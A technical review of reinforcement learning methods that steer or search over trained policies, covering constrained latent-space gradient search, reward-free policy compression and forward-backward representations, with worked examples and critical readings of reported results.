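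A made-up example shows one update for a two-number vector h = (x, y), with all returns in thousands. The predicted returns are v₁ = 2x and v₂ = y − x/2 − 2, which equal 8 and −4 at the starting point (4, 0). The target is 6 and the limit is −3, so c = 1. The multiplier λ starts at 1, the step sizes are 0.05 for the vector and 0.5 for the multiplier, and no projection is applied yet.

The gradient of the squared error at this point is (8, 0), because only x affects the forward return. The gradient of c is (0.5, −1). Adding λ times the gradient of c to the first gradient gives (8.5, −1), and a step against this leads to (3.575, 0.05), where the predicted forward return is 7.15 and the predicted energy return is −3.74. The energy return is still 0.74 short of the limit, so λ rises from 1 to 1.37.

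With the minus sign, the gradient would be (7.5, 1). The energy return would still improve slightly on this step, to −3.86, because the runner slows down, but y would fall when it should rise. Near the target speed, the squared error has almost no effect on the vector, and the multiplier term would lower the energy return with every step.

### Keeping the search near the training policies

The regressors were trained only on the vectors of training policies, so a search that moves away from those vectors can exploit the regressors' errors. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Decision Transformer* that this kind of exploitation explains why many methods that learn from fixed datasets need pessimistic value estimates.

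Two features of this system make the problem worse. The first is that each regressor receives only its own four-number projection of h, so its gradient can point along only four of the 32 dimensions. In HalfCheetah, with two regressors, an unprojected search can change the vector along at most eight directions, but the decoder uses all 32. A search for a slower runner that starts from a fast one therefore leaves at least 24 directions unchanged. If slow and fast runners in the data also differ along those directions, for instance because their gaits differ, the resulting vector combines traits that no training policy has.

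The regressors predict the returns of the policies that produced the recorded data, not those of the decoded copies. The two sets of returns roughly agree on the training data, because the decoder reproduces returns well there, but nothing in the training makes them agree at other vectors.

The projection P addresses the drift. At each iteration, Li and colleagues find the training vectors closest to the current h and compute their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which these neighbours vary most. They set P = VVᵀ, where the columns of V are the top p directions. Multiplying the gradient by P keeps only the part that lies along those directions. The result approximates a step along the surface on which the training vectors lie, so the method is described as a projection onto the local tangent space.

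In the two-number example, suppose the neighbours of (4, 0) lie along a line with direction (0.8, −0.6), so that slower runners in the data also have a higher y. Projecting the earlier step onto this line leads to (3.70, 0.22), where the predictions are 7.41 and −3.63, compared with 7.15 and −3.74 for the unprojected step. The projected step slows the runner less but saves more energy, because the two changes go together in the data.

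To test the projection, Li and colleagues ran the same request with and without it. At intermediate points on each path, they decoded the vector, ran the policy in the simulator and compared its returns with the predictions. Without the projection, predicted and realised returns diverged. They conclude that the search had entered regions where the regressors were unreliable and the decoder no longer produced coherent behaviour. They call the projection critical, but they tested this on only one request. Their larger comparison does not include a version of the method without the projection, so its average contribution is unknown.

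The projection also restricts only the direction of each step, not the vector's position, so it cannot pull back a vector that has already drifted away from the data. A search that continues past the last policy in a line of training policies is still extrapolating, even though every step follows the data's main direction. The choice of p matters too. With all 32 directions the projection does nothing, and with very few it may remove the only helpful move. The paper gives neither p nor the number of neighbours.

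Another remedy is to send the gradient through the policy itself. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) uses a critic, a learned estimate of how good an action is in a given state, instead of a value estimate in the latent space. It passes the critic's gradient back through the frozen part of the network that turns a latent vector into an action, so the score depends on the action the policy actually produces. The critic can still be wrong about unfamiliar actions. The method also trains a further network to choose the latent vectors, so it does not handle a new request by search alone.

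### From a forward return of 8,000 to 6,000

The paper's main example starts from a fast, wasteful runner with a forward return of about 8,000 and an energy return of about −4,000. The request, as above, is a forward return of 6,000 with an energy return no lower than −3,000. The search quickly leaves the forbidden region, then moves along the edge of the permitted region towards the target without crossing back. It stops when the forward return is close enough to the target.

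The multiplier should make the vector follow the edge of the limit. When the vector drifts back over the limit, λ rises and pushes it back within the limit. When the limit holds with room to spare, λ falls and the forward target dominates.

Li and colleagues show two more cases. In the first, the runner starts with a forward return of about 2,000 and an energy return of about −2,200, and the target is a forward return of 7,000 with the energy limit left at −2,200. The new runner has to be three and a half times as fast on the same energy, so it needs a much more efficient gait. The training data probably contain examples of such improvement, since they include checkpoints from both early training, when runners waste effort, and later training. The second case again starts at 8,000 and −4,000, but the target is 4,500 with a limit of −500, so the runner has to keep a little over half its speed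 on an eighth of the energy.

In both cases the path reaches its target within the limit. The plots for all three cases show the vector's path over a map of returns. They show that the space is orderly enough to navigate, but not what the decoded runners scored in the simulator.

### Results on 100 requests

Li and colleagues used 100 random requests, each with a starting vector, forward target and energy limit, to compare the full method with three others whose latent spaces were trained differently. The first is the plain VAE from the regression test. The second adds InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that pulls together two samples from the same run and pushes other runs away, whatever their returns. The third keeps the ordering loss but uses an ordinary autoencoder, which gives each policy a single point instead of a distribution.

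| Latent space | Success | Target error | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98% | 11.67% | 0.13% |
| Plain VAE | 11% | 40.8% | 44.13% |
| VAE with InfoNCE | 55% | 25.47% | 8.93% |
| Autoencoder with the ordering loss | 62% | 12.44% | 3.56% |

The success column gives the share of requests for which the search ended at a vector that meets the request according to the learned regressors. The two error columns come from running the decoded policies in the simulator. Target error is how far the realised forward return was from the target, and constraint violation is the size of any breach of the energy limit. Only these two error columns measure objective fidelity in the sense used earlier.

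The success rate of 98 per cent therefore means that the search registered a solution for 98 of the 100 requests, not that 98 runners did what the user asked. The realised forward return still missed its target by an average of almost 12 per cent, or about 700 for a target of 6,000. Only two searches failed, so most of this error must come from the regressors and the decoder. An error of this size is plausible, since reconstruction alone can shift returns by up to about 10 per cent.

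The plain VAE's 44 per cent violation, by contrast, reflects failed searches more than misleading predictions. According to the model's own predictions, the search failed in 89 of the 100 requests, so many of the simulated policies came from vectors already predicted to be unsuitable.

The far better results in the energy column do not show that the energy regressor is more accurate than the forward one, because a limit counts errors in one direction only. If the limit and the regressor's prediction are both −3,000 and the runner scores −2,600, the prediction is off by 400 but the recorded violation is zero. Random limits may also be loose. If the target is slow and the energy allowance is generous, any runner near the target would satisfy the limit. The paper does not report the ranges from which the requests were drawn, or how many of the limits restricted the solution.

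An average breach of 0.13 per cent could mean a trivial breach in every run, or 99 runs with no breach and one that exceeds its limit by 13 per cent. A more informative test would also count the breaches, as *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) does for robot tasks with obstacles added at deployment. It gives any run with a violation a score of zero and measures the amount of violation separately. Even with a count of breaches, the test would only cover totals over a run, so it could miss brief moments of harm.

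A consistent bias in the energy regressor would be particularly damaging. In ordinary reward maximisation, adding 200 to every estimate doesn't change which policy is best. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit compares the estimate with a fixed number, so the same bias leads to the wrong multiplier. If the estimates are 200 too high, a search that stops at an estimated −3,000 produces a runner whose true value is −3,200. If they are 200 too low, the runner stays further within the limit than it needs to. A user who knew the typical error could ask for −2,700 when the real limit is −3,000, though the runner would be somewhat slower.

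Replacing InfoNCE with the ordering loss cuts the target error from about 25 to 12 per cent, which supports the view that steering depends on how policies are arranged in the space as well as on telling them apart. The ordinary autoencoder has almost the same target error as the full method, so the variational part mainly helps the search to finish and to stay within the limit. Li and colleagues attribute this to a smoother and better connected space.

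The scale of the vectors could also be part of the reason. The KL term keeps the full method's vectors close to a standard size. The ordinary autoencoder has no such term, so its vectors may be much farther apart. If all four searches used the same step size and number of steps, those in a larger space would cover less of the distance to the target. The gap between 98 and 62 requests is too large to come from the random choice of requests, but the table has no error bars, so it is unknown whether the gap would remain after retraining the networks or retuning the search.

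The paper does not compare its gradient search with a simple lookup. The training set contains 480 HalfCheetah policies with known returns, so a user could pick the one closest to the target among those within the limit. The returns of that policy would be measured rather than predicted. With two objectives and hundreds of policies, the closest match might well be within 12 per cent of most targets. Search should become more useful as the number of objectives grows, because a fixed set of policies then covers a smaller share of the possible requests.

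### New thresholds on familiar objectives

Li and colleagues describe the constraints in these tests as previously unseen, though only the thresholds are new. The system had never had to meet a limit of −3,000, but its training already used the two objectives, forward and energy returns, to label every run, shape the latent space through the ordering loss, and train the regressors.

Suppose the user instead wants to limit how high the runner lifts its head. The stored states include the height of the body, so a researcher could compute the new return for every recorded run without using the simulator. The system would still need to train a new projection and a new regressor, so the result would no longer be zero-shot. There would also be no reason to expect the latent space to be ordered by head height. The plain VAE, which does not order its vectors by any return, succeeded in 11 per cent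 of requests. A new objective would probably do better than that if it were correlated with speed or energy, but might not if it were unrelated to them.

Some limits do not suit this kind of search. *CS-Pi* (2026), a method for robot arms, gives the example of an arm that must not touch a wine glass. An action either touches the glass or does not, so the search has no gradient to follow. The energy limit avoids this problem because a learned regressor turns it into a smooth function of h. A designer could do the same for the glass by predicting the expected number of touches per run, but the search would then control only the average number of touches and could not rule one out.

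The paper also tests steering only on HalfCheetah, with two objectives, though it reports reconstruction for a hopper, a walker, an ant and a humanoid. HalfCheetah is an easier test because the simulator does not end the run when the body falls. A hopper's run ends when it falls, so a small error in the decoded policy can eliminate most of its return, and the regressors would have to predict a much less smooth function. Tests on the three-objective versions of the hopper and ant would also show whether the method can handle two limits at once.

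Li and colleagues posted the paper on 29 January 2026 and do not appear to have revised it or published a follow-up since. Related work on steering frozen policies has continued, including a system by Zhang and colleagues that also adjusts a policy vector by gradient descent but allows a sequence of vectors, each held constant for one stretch of a task. Li, Rozada and Ribeiro's search returns one vector for the whole run, so it cannot satisfy a request such as "sprint first, then save energy" unless a single training policy already behaves that way.

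### Search compared with conditioning

A more common way to control a trained agent is to give it the desired outcome as an input. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen and colleagues train a transformer on recorded runs in which each state is paired with the return still to be earned from that point. The network learns to predict the action the recorded agent took. At test time the user enters a desired return, and after each step the program subtracts the reward just received. The Decision Diffuser, from *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* by Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), generates a sequence of future states from noise, guided by a label for the desired return, constraint or skill. A second network then predicts the action that leads from the current state to the next one in that sequence.

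Li and colleagues argue for search rather than conditioning because conditional generators can handle only the kinds of condition and the constraint labels that appear in their training data. Search instead solves an optimisation problem, which can combine the predicted returns in ways nobody planned for.

Conditioning is more flexible than this suggests. Liu and colleagues give a transformer two inputs, the return still to be earned and the cost still allowed, so the user can set a new cost limit without retraining or solving an optimisation problem. The HalfCheetah tests involve the same kind of novelty. The Decision Diffuser can also combine conditions that never appeared together in training. Ajay and colleagues trained it on 10,000 block-stacking demonstrations, each satisfying one constraint of the form "this block above that one". They then imposed several constraints at once by adding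 up the guidance from each label. The model succeeded in 60 per cent of stacking tasks and 67 per cent of rearrangement tasks, compared with 58 and 63 per cent for single constraints.

Search has a clearer advantage when the constraint is an inequality. A conditional generator is given target values to match, so the user has to specify a return and a cost that can be achieved together. Bai and colleagues observe that this obscures the difference between a return to be maximised and a cost that only has to stay below a limit. A search needs only the limit, and its result can use any amount of energy within it. Search can also handle a target that no label describes, such as a given forward return per unit of energy, as long as the target is a differentiable function of the predictions.

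Conditioning becomes unreliable for rare requests. For an idealised generator with unlimited data, Bai and colleagues bound the gap between the requested and realised values by a constant times ε(1/α + 2)H². Here ε measures how random the environment is, H is the length of a run, and α is the probability that a recorded run achieves the requested return and cost, taken at the starting state where that probability is lowest. If α falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the bound grows about 84 times, and if no recorded run achieves the requested return and cost, there is no bound. As printed, the inequality for cost doesn't limit how far the realised cost can exceed the requested cost, which is what matters for safety, but only how far it can fall below it.

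Search has no comparable bound and also depends on the data, because the decoder and the regressors are reliable only near training policies. Search can also exploit errors in the regressors, a risk that conditioning avoids because it does not optimise a learned function at test time. A return-conditioned agent can also correct itself during a run, because its remaining target changes with every reward it receives, while a policy vector stays fixed until someone changes it.

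On HalfCheetah, Chen and colleagues achieved returns that almost exactly matched the requested ones over a wide range. They used a different dataset and set no energy limit, so their result is not directly comparable with the latent search's 11.67 per cent target error. But it makes return conditioning a strong candidate for meeting the forward target, and a version with a cost input could also handle the energy limit. The comparison on 100 requests did not include either version, so the case for preferring search over them still rests on argument.

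## Policy compression: matching visited states instead of actions

Li, Rozada and Ribeiro train their decoder to reproduce a policy's actions, although users usually care more about where those actions lead. A group at the Politecnico di Milano built a compression method that matches actions and then a successor that matches visited states, so the two approaches can be compared directly. Both methods learn their latent space without a reward. The user supplies a reward afterwards, and the system searches for a good policy vector by running candidates in the environment.

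In earlier work from the group, *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, Del Col and Restelli looked for a finite set of policies that could represent all the others, since many policies produce very similar state-action distributions. The newer methods instead keep a continuous space and reduce its number of dimensions.

### Compressing a network's weights

*From Parameters to Behaviors* (Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder to turn a policy network's weights θ into a policy vector z with 1 to 16 entries, and a decoder to turn z back into a complete list of weights. The largest policy network in the paper has 121,801 weights, which the encoder compresses to as little as one number.

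Since different weights can compute the same policy, Tenedini and colleagues do not train the decoder to reproduce the weights themselves. They compare what the original and decoded policies do in a sample of states:

loss = average of ‖π(s) − π̂(s)‖² over policies and states,

where π(s) is the original policy's action and π̂(s) the decoded policy's. The decoder can return completely different weights as long as the actions agree.

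For the simulated robots, the states in this loss are sampled uniformly from a plausible range for each variable. No policy has to run in the environment, so this stage takes little compute. But the hopper's state has 11 variables, and many random combinations of joint angles and velocities presumably never occur while it moves. The loss weights errors in those states as heavily as errors in states the robot visits constantly.

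The training policies have random weights. Tenedini and colleagues score each one by the average distance between its actions and those of its 15 nearest neighbours, and keep the highest-scoring tenth.

To test the latent space, they decode many vectors from it, run the resulting policies and compute performance recovery, which is the best return found in the latent space divided by the best return in the training set, after subtracting the worst training return from both. They used a two-dimensional latent space for networks of 1,185 weights in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb a hill. Recovery was 1.01 for reaching the goal and between 0.44 and 0.71 for a reward based on the car's height, depending on how many policies they had generated.

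Performance recovery shows whether the space contains a good policy somewhere. It does not measure reconstruction fidelity.

### How small action errors compound

Suppose a cart sits on a frictionless track. At each step the action adds to its velocity, and the velocity then adds to its position. The original policy always outputs zero, so the cart stays where it is.

One decoded copy outputs 0.01 at every step. The cart's velocity after t steps is 0.01t, so in 100 steps it travels 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 50.5 units. Another copy pushes with 0.1 whenever the cart is at rest and brakes with −0.1 whenever it is moving. The cart's velocity then alternates between 0.1 and 0, so in 100 steps it travels only 5 units.

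The squared action error is 0.0001 for the steady push and 0.01 for the alternating one. An action-matching loss is therefore 100 times lower for the steady push, even though that copy ends up ten times farther from the original. The distance depends on whether the errors accumulate, which the loss doesn't capture because it measures the error at each state separately.

Falls make the problem worse. If a decoded hopper has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step, it lasts about 100 steps on average, even if the original would stay up for all 1,000. Tenedini and colleagues justify action matching with a known bound on how much the visited states can differ when the difference in actions is small enough. The bound weakens as episodes get longer, so it guarantees little over 1,000 steps.

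### Choosing policies by the states they visit

*Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues, 2026) uses visited states both to select the training policies and to train the autoencoder. Its occupancy measure is the average share of an episode's time steps that a policy spends in each state, without discounting or actions.

They generate 50,000 policies for each environment by drawing every weight uniformly between −2.5 and 2.5. The networks have two hidden layers of 32 units, or 1,218 weights for Mountain Car, 1,412 for a two-jointed arm called Reacher, and 1,638 for Hopper. Each policy i receives a uniqueness score,

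score = H(dᵢ) + KL(dᵢ ‖ d_pop),

where dᵢ is the policy's state occupancy and d_pop is the average over the population. The entropy H is large when a policy spreads its time over many states, and the KL divergence is large when it goes where the others do not. The average score over all policies equals the entropy of d_pop, so a high-scoring policy contributes more than its share to the population's coverage. Fraschini and colleagues keep the top 5 per cent, which is 2,500 policies.

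They describe the score as favouring policies that both explore widely and differ from the rest. However, written out, H(dᵢ) is the average of −log dᵢ(s) over the states the policy visits, and the KL term is the average of log dᵢ(s) − log d_pop(s). The log dᵢ(s) terms cancel, leaving

score = average of −log d_pop(s) over the policy's own states.

The score therefore measures how rare a policy's states are in the population, and does not separately count how widely the policy explores. Suppose the population spends 90 per cent of its time in state A and 10 per cent in state B. A policy that stays in A scores 0.11, and one that divides its time equally scores 1.20. A policy that stays in B scores highest, at 2.30, even though it never visits A.

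Selecting policies by how rare their visited states are may suit locomotion tasks. Most random Hopper policies fall quickly, so a policy that stays upright visits rare states and will tend to score highly. In Reacher, selection by actions often discarded the few high-return policies, while selection by occupancy kept them, although neither score uses rewards.

The better selection takes many environment steps because every candidate policy must run in the environment before it can be scored. In Mountain Car, running each of 50,000 policies for at least one episode of up to 999 steps can require about 50 million steps. *Advancing Behavioral Compression in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Fraschini's master's thesis on the same method, plots the later searches in Mountain Car over 250,000 steps. The preparation happens once and serves every later task, but the learning curves exclude it,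 so they understate the total number of steps for a user with only a few tasks.

### Matching the population's occupancy

The training loss is the KL divergence from the original population's average occupancy to that of the decoded population. Computing it directly would mean running the decoded policies after every update of the autoencoder. Fraschini and colleagues avoid this by reusing the recorded runs of the original policies and changing how much each run counts. The weight of a recorded run τ is

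w(τ) = Σ p(τ | decoded policy) / Σ p(τ | original policy),

with each sum over the policies in the population. If two original policies produce a run with probabilities 0.4 and 0, and their decoded versions produce it with probabilities 0.1 and 0.1, its weight is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

The probability of a run is the probability of its first state, multiplied at each step by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. The environment's factors are the same for every policy, so they come out of both sums and cancel. Only the action probabilities remain, and the program can compute and differentiate them without a model of the environment. The program then scales the weights to add up to one and estimates the divergence by comparing the total weight of each state's 30 nearest neighbours with the weight they would have if nothing had changed.

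This estimate is fragile for long runs. If decoding lowers the probability density of every action by 1 per cent, the weight of a 1,000-step run falls by a factor of about 23,000, so a few runs can dominate the total. Fraschini and colleagues use 20 runs per policy. They also run the policies without randomness but calculate the weights as if the actions had been random, which they acknowledge biases the estimate.

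Scaling the weights can also hide new behaviour. For example, the decoded policies might make every recorded run half as likely because half of their own runs go somewhere no original policy went. All the weights would then halve, the scaling would double them again, and the estimated loss would not change. A low loss is therefore no evidence that the decoded policies stay within the states in the data.

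### Coverage at the expense of individual policies

The decoder can match the population's average without reproducing each policy. If one policy always goes left and another always goes right, the decoder can swap them and still match the average. In a task with a single decision, it could replace both with two copies of a policy that picks left or right with equal probability. The population would cover the same states, but a user could no longer choose a direction.

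Fraschini and colleagues accept this deliberately. They argue that copying every policy is too strict and makes it harder to get a smooth latent space. Their training procedure restores some of the strictness because it compares averages within random batches of five policies. Swapping two policies doesn't change the loss if both are in the batch, but raises it if only one is.

If every possible batch of five policies matched exactly, each policy would also have to match exactly. Swapping one policy in a batch for another would leave the total error at zero, so all policies would have the same error, and five equal errors add up to zero only if each is zero.

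In practice, a few latent numbers cannot fit 2,500 policies perfectly, and under the stopping rule each policy appears in only about five to twelve batches. Batch size still matters, and Fraschini and colleagues report that small batches keep the decoder from collapsing to a single average policy.

The remaining error falls mostly on rare behaviour. Among several thousand Hopper policies, Fraschini found fewer than a dozen with high returns for moving forwards or backwards. The selection kept them because they had the highest uniqueness scores, but they make up so little of the average occupancy that the autoencoder could reproduce them poorly without adding much to its error. Fraschini calls this "latent smoothing".

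For safety, the loss of individual fidelity matters more than the loss of high returns. A decoded policy may enter a region its original always avoided, as long as other decoded policies spend correspondingly less time there. The published experiments evaluate returns and the layout of the latent space, but not how closely each decoded policy follows its original. A user who has checked that a training policy is safe would therefore have to check its decoded version too.

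### Searching by trial

Once the user supplies a reward, both methods freeze the decoder and search over policy vectors with Policy Gradient with Parameter-based Exploration (PGPE). PGPE keeps a Gaussian distribution over these vectors. It draws several vectors, decodes each into a policy, runs the policies, and shifts the distribution towards the vectors whose policies received more reward.

Suppose the vector is a single number z, its distribution has mean m = 0 and standard deviation σ = 1, and PGPE draws z = 1 and z = −1. If their returns are 30 and 10, PGPE estimates the gradient for the mean by averaging return × (z − m)/σ², which gives (30 − 10)/2 = 10. The mean therefore moves towards 1. PGPE similarly adjusts the standard deviation, which controls how widely it searches.

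The calculation uses only the returns, so the reward does not have to be differentiable. But it works poorly in spaces with thousands of dimensions, which is why compression helps. In Fraschini's Mountain Car experiments, PGPE on the raw weights never found the goal when the only reward was for reaching it.

PGPE runs every candidate, so unlike Li, Rozada and Ribeiro's gradient search, it does not depend on learned return predictors. A lucky episode can still make it overestimate a candidate's return.

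The search requires new interaction with the environment. Each update uses eight vectors, so it takes at least eight episodes. Fraschini and colleagues also add a warm start, which tries 40 random vectors in a three-dimensional space, 56 in five dimensions or 80 in eight, and begins the search from the best. Forty episodes can take up to about 40,000 steps, so the method is better described as fast adaptation, although they write that in Mountain Car the warm start seemingly turns the problem into zero-shot optimisation. On a real robot, the random vectors could cause falls and collisions, so the search would need safeguards.

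### What changed on Hopper

Fraschini and colleagues combined each score with each loss on Hopper to separate the effects of selection and training. They decoded vectors from across the latent space and coloured each point by its policy's return.

| Selection score | Training loss | Resulting latent space |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Actions | Little structure, mostly low returns |
| Actions | Occupancy | Returns change more smoothly, but few are high |
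| Occupancy | Actions | High returns appear in scattered places |
| Occupancy | Occupancy | High returns form connected regions |

The pattern makes sense because selection determines which behaviours are available, and the loss determines whether similar ones end up close together. However, these are judgements by eye, from two- and three-dimensional spaces trained with two random seeds each.

The compared losses also differ in both what they match and which states they use. The occupancy loss evaluates actions along recorded runs, while the original action loss uses random states that a hopper may never reach. Matching actions only in recorded states, as Li, Rozada and Ribeiro do, might close part of the gap. The comparison omits that version, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from matching occupancy.

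In Mountain Car and Reacher, searching the occupancy-based space gave results comparable to those from searching the action-based space and from standard reinforcement learning algorithms. In Hopper, the search in the action-based space collapsed, while the search in the occupancy-based space remained competitive with the standard algorithms.

This collapse seems to conflict with the earlier results of Tenedini and colleagues, whose action-based space had a performance recovery above 1 on every Hopper task. With five latent dimensions, recovery was 1.33 for moving forwards and 2.66 for moving backwards, though the 95 per cent interval for the latter was 0.95 to 5.96. Both results can be right, because recovery compares the best of 10,000 decoded policies with the best of a random training set, and this ratio can exceed 1 when both are poor. PGPE also has to find a good vector, which is difficult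 if the good ones are scattered.

The occupancy-based method's absolute scores on Hopper are also low. The backward task gives one point for each step on which the robot moves backwards faster than 1 metre per second, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In Fraschini's thesis, the return axis for this task ends at about 50. A simulated step lasts 0.008 seconds, so 50 points represent 0.4 seconds of fast backward movement, which is too brief to be sustained hopping.

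The standard Hopper reward gives one point per step for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large actions. The highest scores in Fraschini's maps of decoded policies are 1,044 points in two dimensions and 1,072 in three. A robot could score about that much by standing nearly still for the whole episode. The latent space includes policies that keep the robot upright, but these scores are only weak evidence that it includes policies that hop.

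The most surprising result is that, on the backward task, Fraschini and colleagues found policies with higher returns than any policy in the training data. This would mean that the decoder can produce useful behaviour absent from its training data. However, Fraschini's thesis reports that the search did not beat the best training policy on any task, and calls this limit a "behavioral ceiling". The two use different search settings, and the later paper plots only the best curve for each family of methods. One task is too little evidence to count on the search exceeding the best training policy when choosing training data.

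In other tasks, the search was limited by the behaviours that random policies produce. In Reacher's radial task, a policy earns points by extending and retracting the arm quickly, which policies with random weights rarely do, and the search fell well short of the standard algorithms. In Mountain Car, the highest scores for height require the car to hover near the goal without touching it, because touching it ends the episode. Random policies almost never do this. Fraschini and colleagues suggest replacing random weights with agents trained to explore, which would add more behaviours to the latent space before the search.

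## Forward-backward representations: from a reward to a policy by one formula

The search methods described so far score or run many candidate vectors before choosing one. A forward-backward (FB) representation replaces the search with a formula. The user attaches rewards to a sample of recorded states and actions, and the program computes the policy vector as a weighted average. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced the method. It underlies many behavioural foundation models, which train without rewards and return a policy for a reward, goal or demonstration given later.

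Whereas the policy vector z represents a recorded behaviour in Li, Rozada and Ribeiro's system, in FB it represents a reward, and π_z is the policy learned for that reward. Since there is no original policy to reconstruct, what matters is how well π_z performs on the reward.

### Deriving the formula

In a finite environment, the successor measure of a policy is a table M, with a row for each starting pair (s,a) and a column for each later pair (s′,a′). Touati and Ollivier drop the factor (1 − γ), so each entry is an expected discounted number of visits. The expected return after taking action a in state s, known as the Q-value, is

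Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′,a′) r(s′,a′),

with the sum over all later pairs. Instead of storing a table for each policy, Touati and Ollivier index a family of policies by a vector z of d numbers and look for two functions, F and B, such that for every z

M(s,a,s′,a′) = F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′),

where M belongs to π_z and ρ is the share of each pair in the training data. The forward function F summarises where π_z goes from (s,a), and the backward function B summarises how an agent gets to (s′,a′). Their product is a ratio: how heavily π_z visits a pair compared with how common that pair is in the data. Only F depends on z.

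Substituting this into the equation for Q lets F come out of the sum, because F does not depend on the later pair. What remains is the average of reward times B over the data:

z_R = E[r(s,a) B(s,a)], with (s,a) drawn from ρ.

The Q-value of any policy π_z under the reward r is then F(s,a,z)ᵀz_R. By definition, π_z takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)ᵀz in each state.

Now set z = z_R. The policy picks the action with the highest F(s,a,z_R)ᵀz_R, which is its own Q-value for r. A policy that takes the best action according to its own Q-values is optimal, by a standard result of reinforcement learning.

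The main theorem is that if the factorisation and the action rule hold exactly for every z, then for any bounded reward the policy π_z with z = z_R is optimal, and F(s,a,z_R)ᵀz_R is the best achievable Q-value. The data must also cover every state-action pair the agent can reach, because a dangerous state missing from the data contributes nothing to z_R, however heavily the user penalises it.

### A reward turned into a vector

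The two-state example from the start shows the formula at work. Call its states 1 and 2 here, since B now means something else. In state 1 the agent can stay or go to state 2, which it never leaves and where it has only one action. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted visits are:

| Policy in state 1 | First action | Visits to (1, stay) | Visits to (1, go) | Visits to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 |
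| Always stay | Go | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Always go | Stay | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Always go | Go | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Suppose each of the three pairs makes up a third of the data. With d = 3, the simplest exact solution gives each pair its own coordinate, so B is (1,0,0) for staying, (0,1,0) for going and (0,0,1) for state 2. F is then three times the matching row of the table.

A reward of 1 for each step in state 1 gives z = (1/3, 1/3, 0). The definition of π_z is circular because F depends on the policy and the policy depends on F, so we have to check which policy is consistent with this z. If π_z always goes, Fᵀz is 1.9 for staying and 1 for going, so the rule picks staying, which is a contradiction. If π_z always stays, Fᵀz is 10 for staying and 1 for going, so the rule picks staying, as assumed. This z therefore gives the policy that stays, which is the right answer. Moving the reward to state 2 changes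 z to (0, 0, 1/3), and the only consistent policy is then the one that goes, with Fᵀz equal to 9 for going and 8.1 for staying.

For a single target state, z is B at that state. To add forbidden states, Touati and Ollivier subtract the B vector of each forbidden state, multiplied by a constant λ. This constant is hard to interpret as a penalty because subtracting λB for a state is equivalent to a penalty of λ divided by that state's share of the data. The same λ therefore gives a rare state a larger penalty than a common one.

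The procedure is zero-shot when the user can write the reward as a function or label stored data with rewards. If rewards can only be observed by acting, the agent first has to return to the environment to collect them.

### The training loss

Training has to find F and B from recorded transitions alone. Each update uses a transition from (s,a) to a next state s₁, a random vector z, the action a₁ that π_z would take in s₁, and an unrelated pair (s′,a′) from the data. The loss is

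½ E[(F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′,a′) − γ F̄(s₁,a₁,z)ᵀB̄(s′,a′))²] − E[F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s,a)].

F̄ and B̄ are slowly updated copies of the two networks, which the update treats as fixed.

The first term enforces consistency over time. Apart from the current step, the discounted visits to any later pair from (s,a) equal γ times those from the next pair, so the two predictions should agree. Predicting zero everywhere would be enough to satisfy this term. The second term accounts for the current step by raising the predicted visits to (s,a) for a run that starts there.

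A direct version of the loss would put that visit into the target as a spike of height 1/ρ, which is infinite in a continuous space. When the square is expanded and averaged over the data, the 1/ρ cancels with the probability of drawing that pair, leaving the second term, which contains no 1/ρ. In the two-state example, let m be the predicted ratio for state 2 visiting itself, and m̄ the slow copy's prediction. With ρ = 1/3, the loss is lowest at m = 3 + 0.9m̄. Repeated updates from zero give 3, 5.7, 8.13 and so on, approaching 30, which is the true 10 visits divided by ρ.

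An extra loss pushes the entries of B to be orthonormal, meaning uncorrelated over the data and equal in size. Without it, F could grow while B shrinks, or the reverse, because multiplying one by a matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves their product unchanged. In training, Touati and Ollivier soften the action rule so that π_z usually but not always takes the top action.

The slow copies keep changing, so this loss does not measure the error in F and B. A user therefore cannot tell from the training curve whether the theorem's condition nearly holds.

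### What the first experiments showed

Touati and Ollivier tested FB in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen. The success rate at reaching goals rose with the dimension d, and the best version matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. About 100 dimensions were enough for Ms. Pac-Man. In that game, F received the whole screen but B received only the player's position, so FB could handle only rewards that depend on position.

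A small d blurs the reward. In one maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped next to its goal instead of on it. Touati and Ollivier expect this, because a low-dimensional approximation keeps long-range structure and loses local detail. An agent that misses a goal by one square loses some reward, but the same error at the edge of a forbidden region could put it inside the region.

They also had the agent reach goals while avoiding forbidden states, and reach the nearer of two goals, which a goal-conditioned agent cannot do without retraining. The paper shows successful trajectories for these tasks but gives no success rates, so the results demonstrate that the formula can express the tasks but not how reliably the agent performs them.

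### Too few dimensions

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) examines when the theorem's condition can hold. The table M is, up to a constant, the inverse of I − γP, where the matrix P holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next. M therefore has full rank, meaning no row is a weighted sum of the others. A product of F and B has rank at most d, so an exact factorisation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. In a continuous space, no finite d is enough.

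Touati and Ollivier had already proved the converse for finite spaces, that this many dimensions suffice. They had also acknowledged that the equality never holds exactly in continuous spaces. According to both papers, then, no network trained for a simulated robot exactly meets the condition of the optimality theorem.

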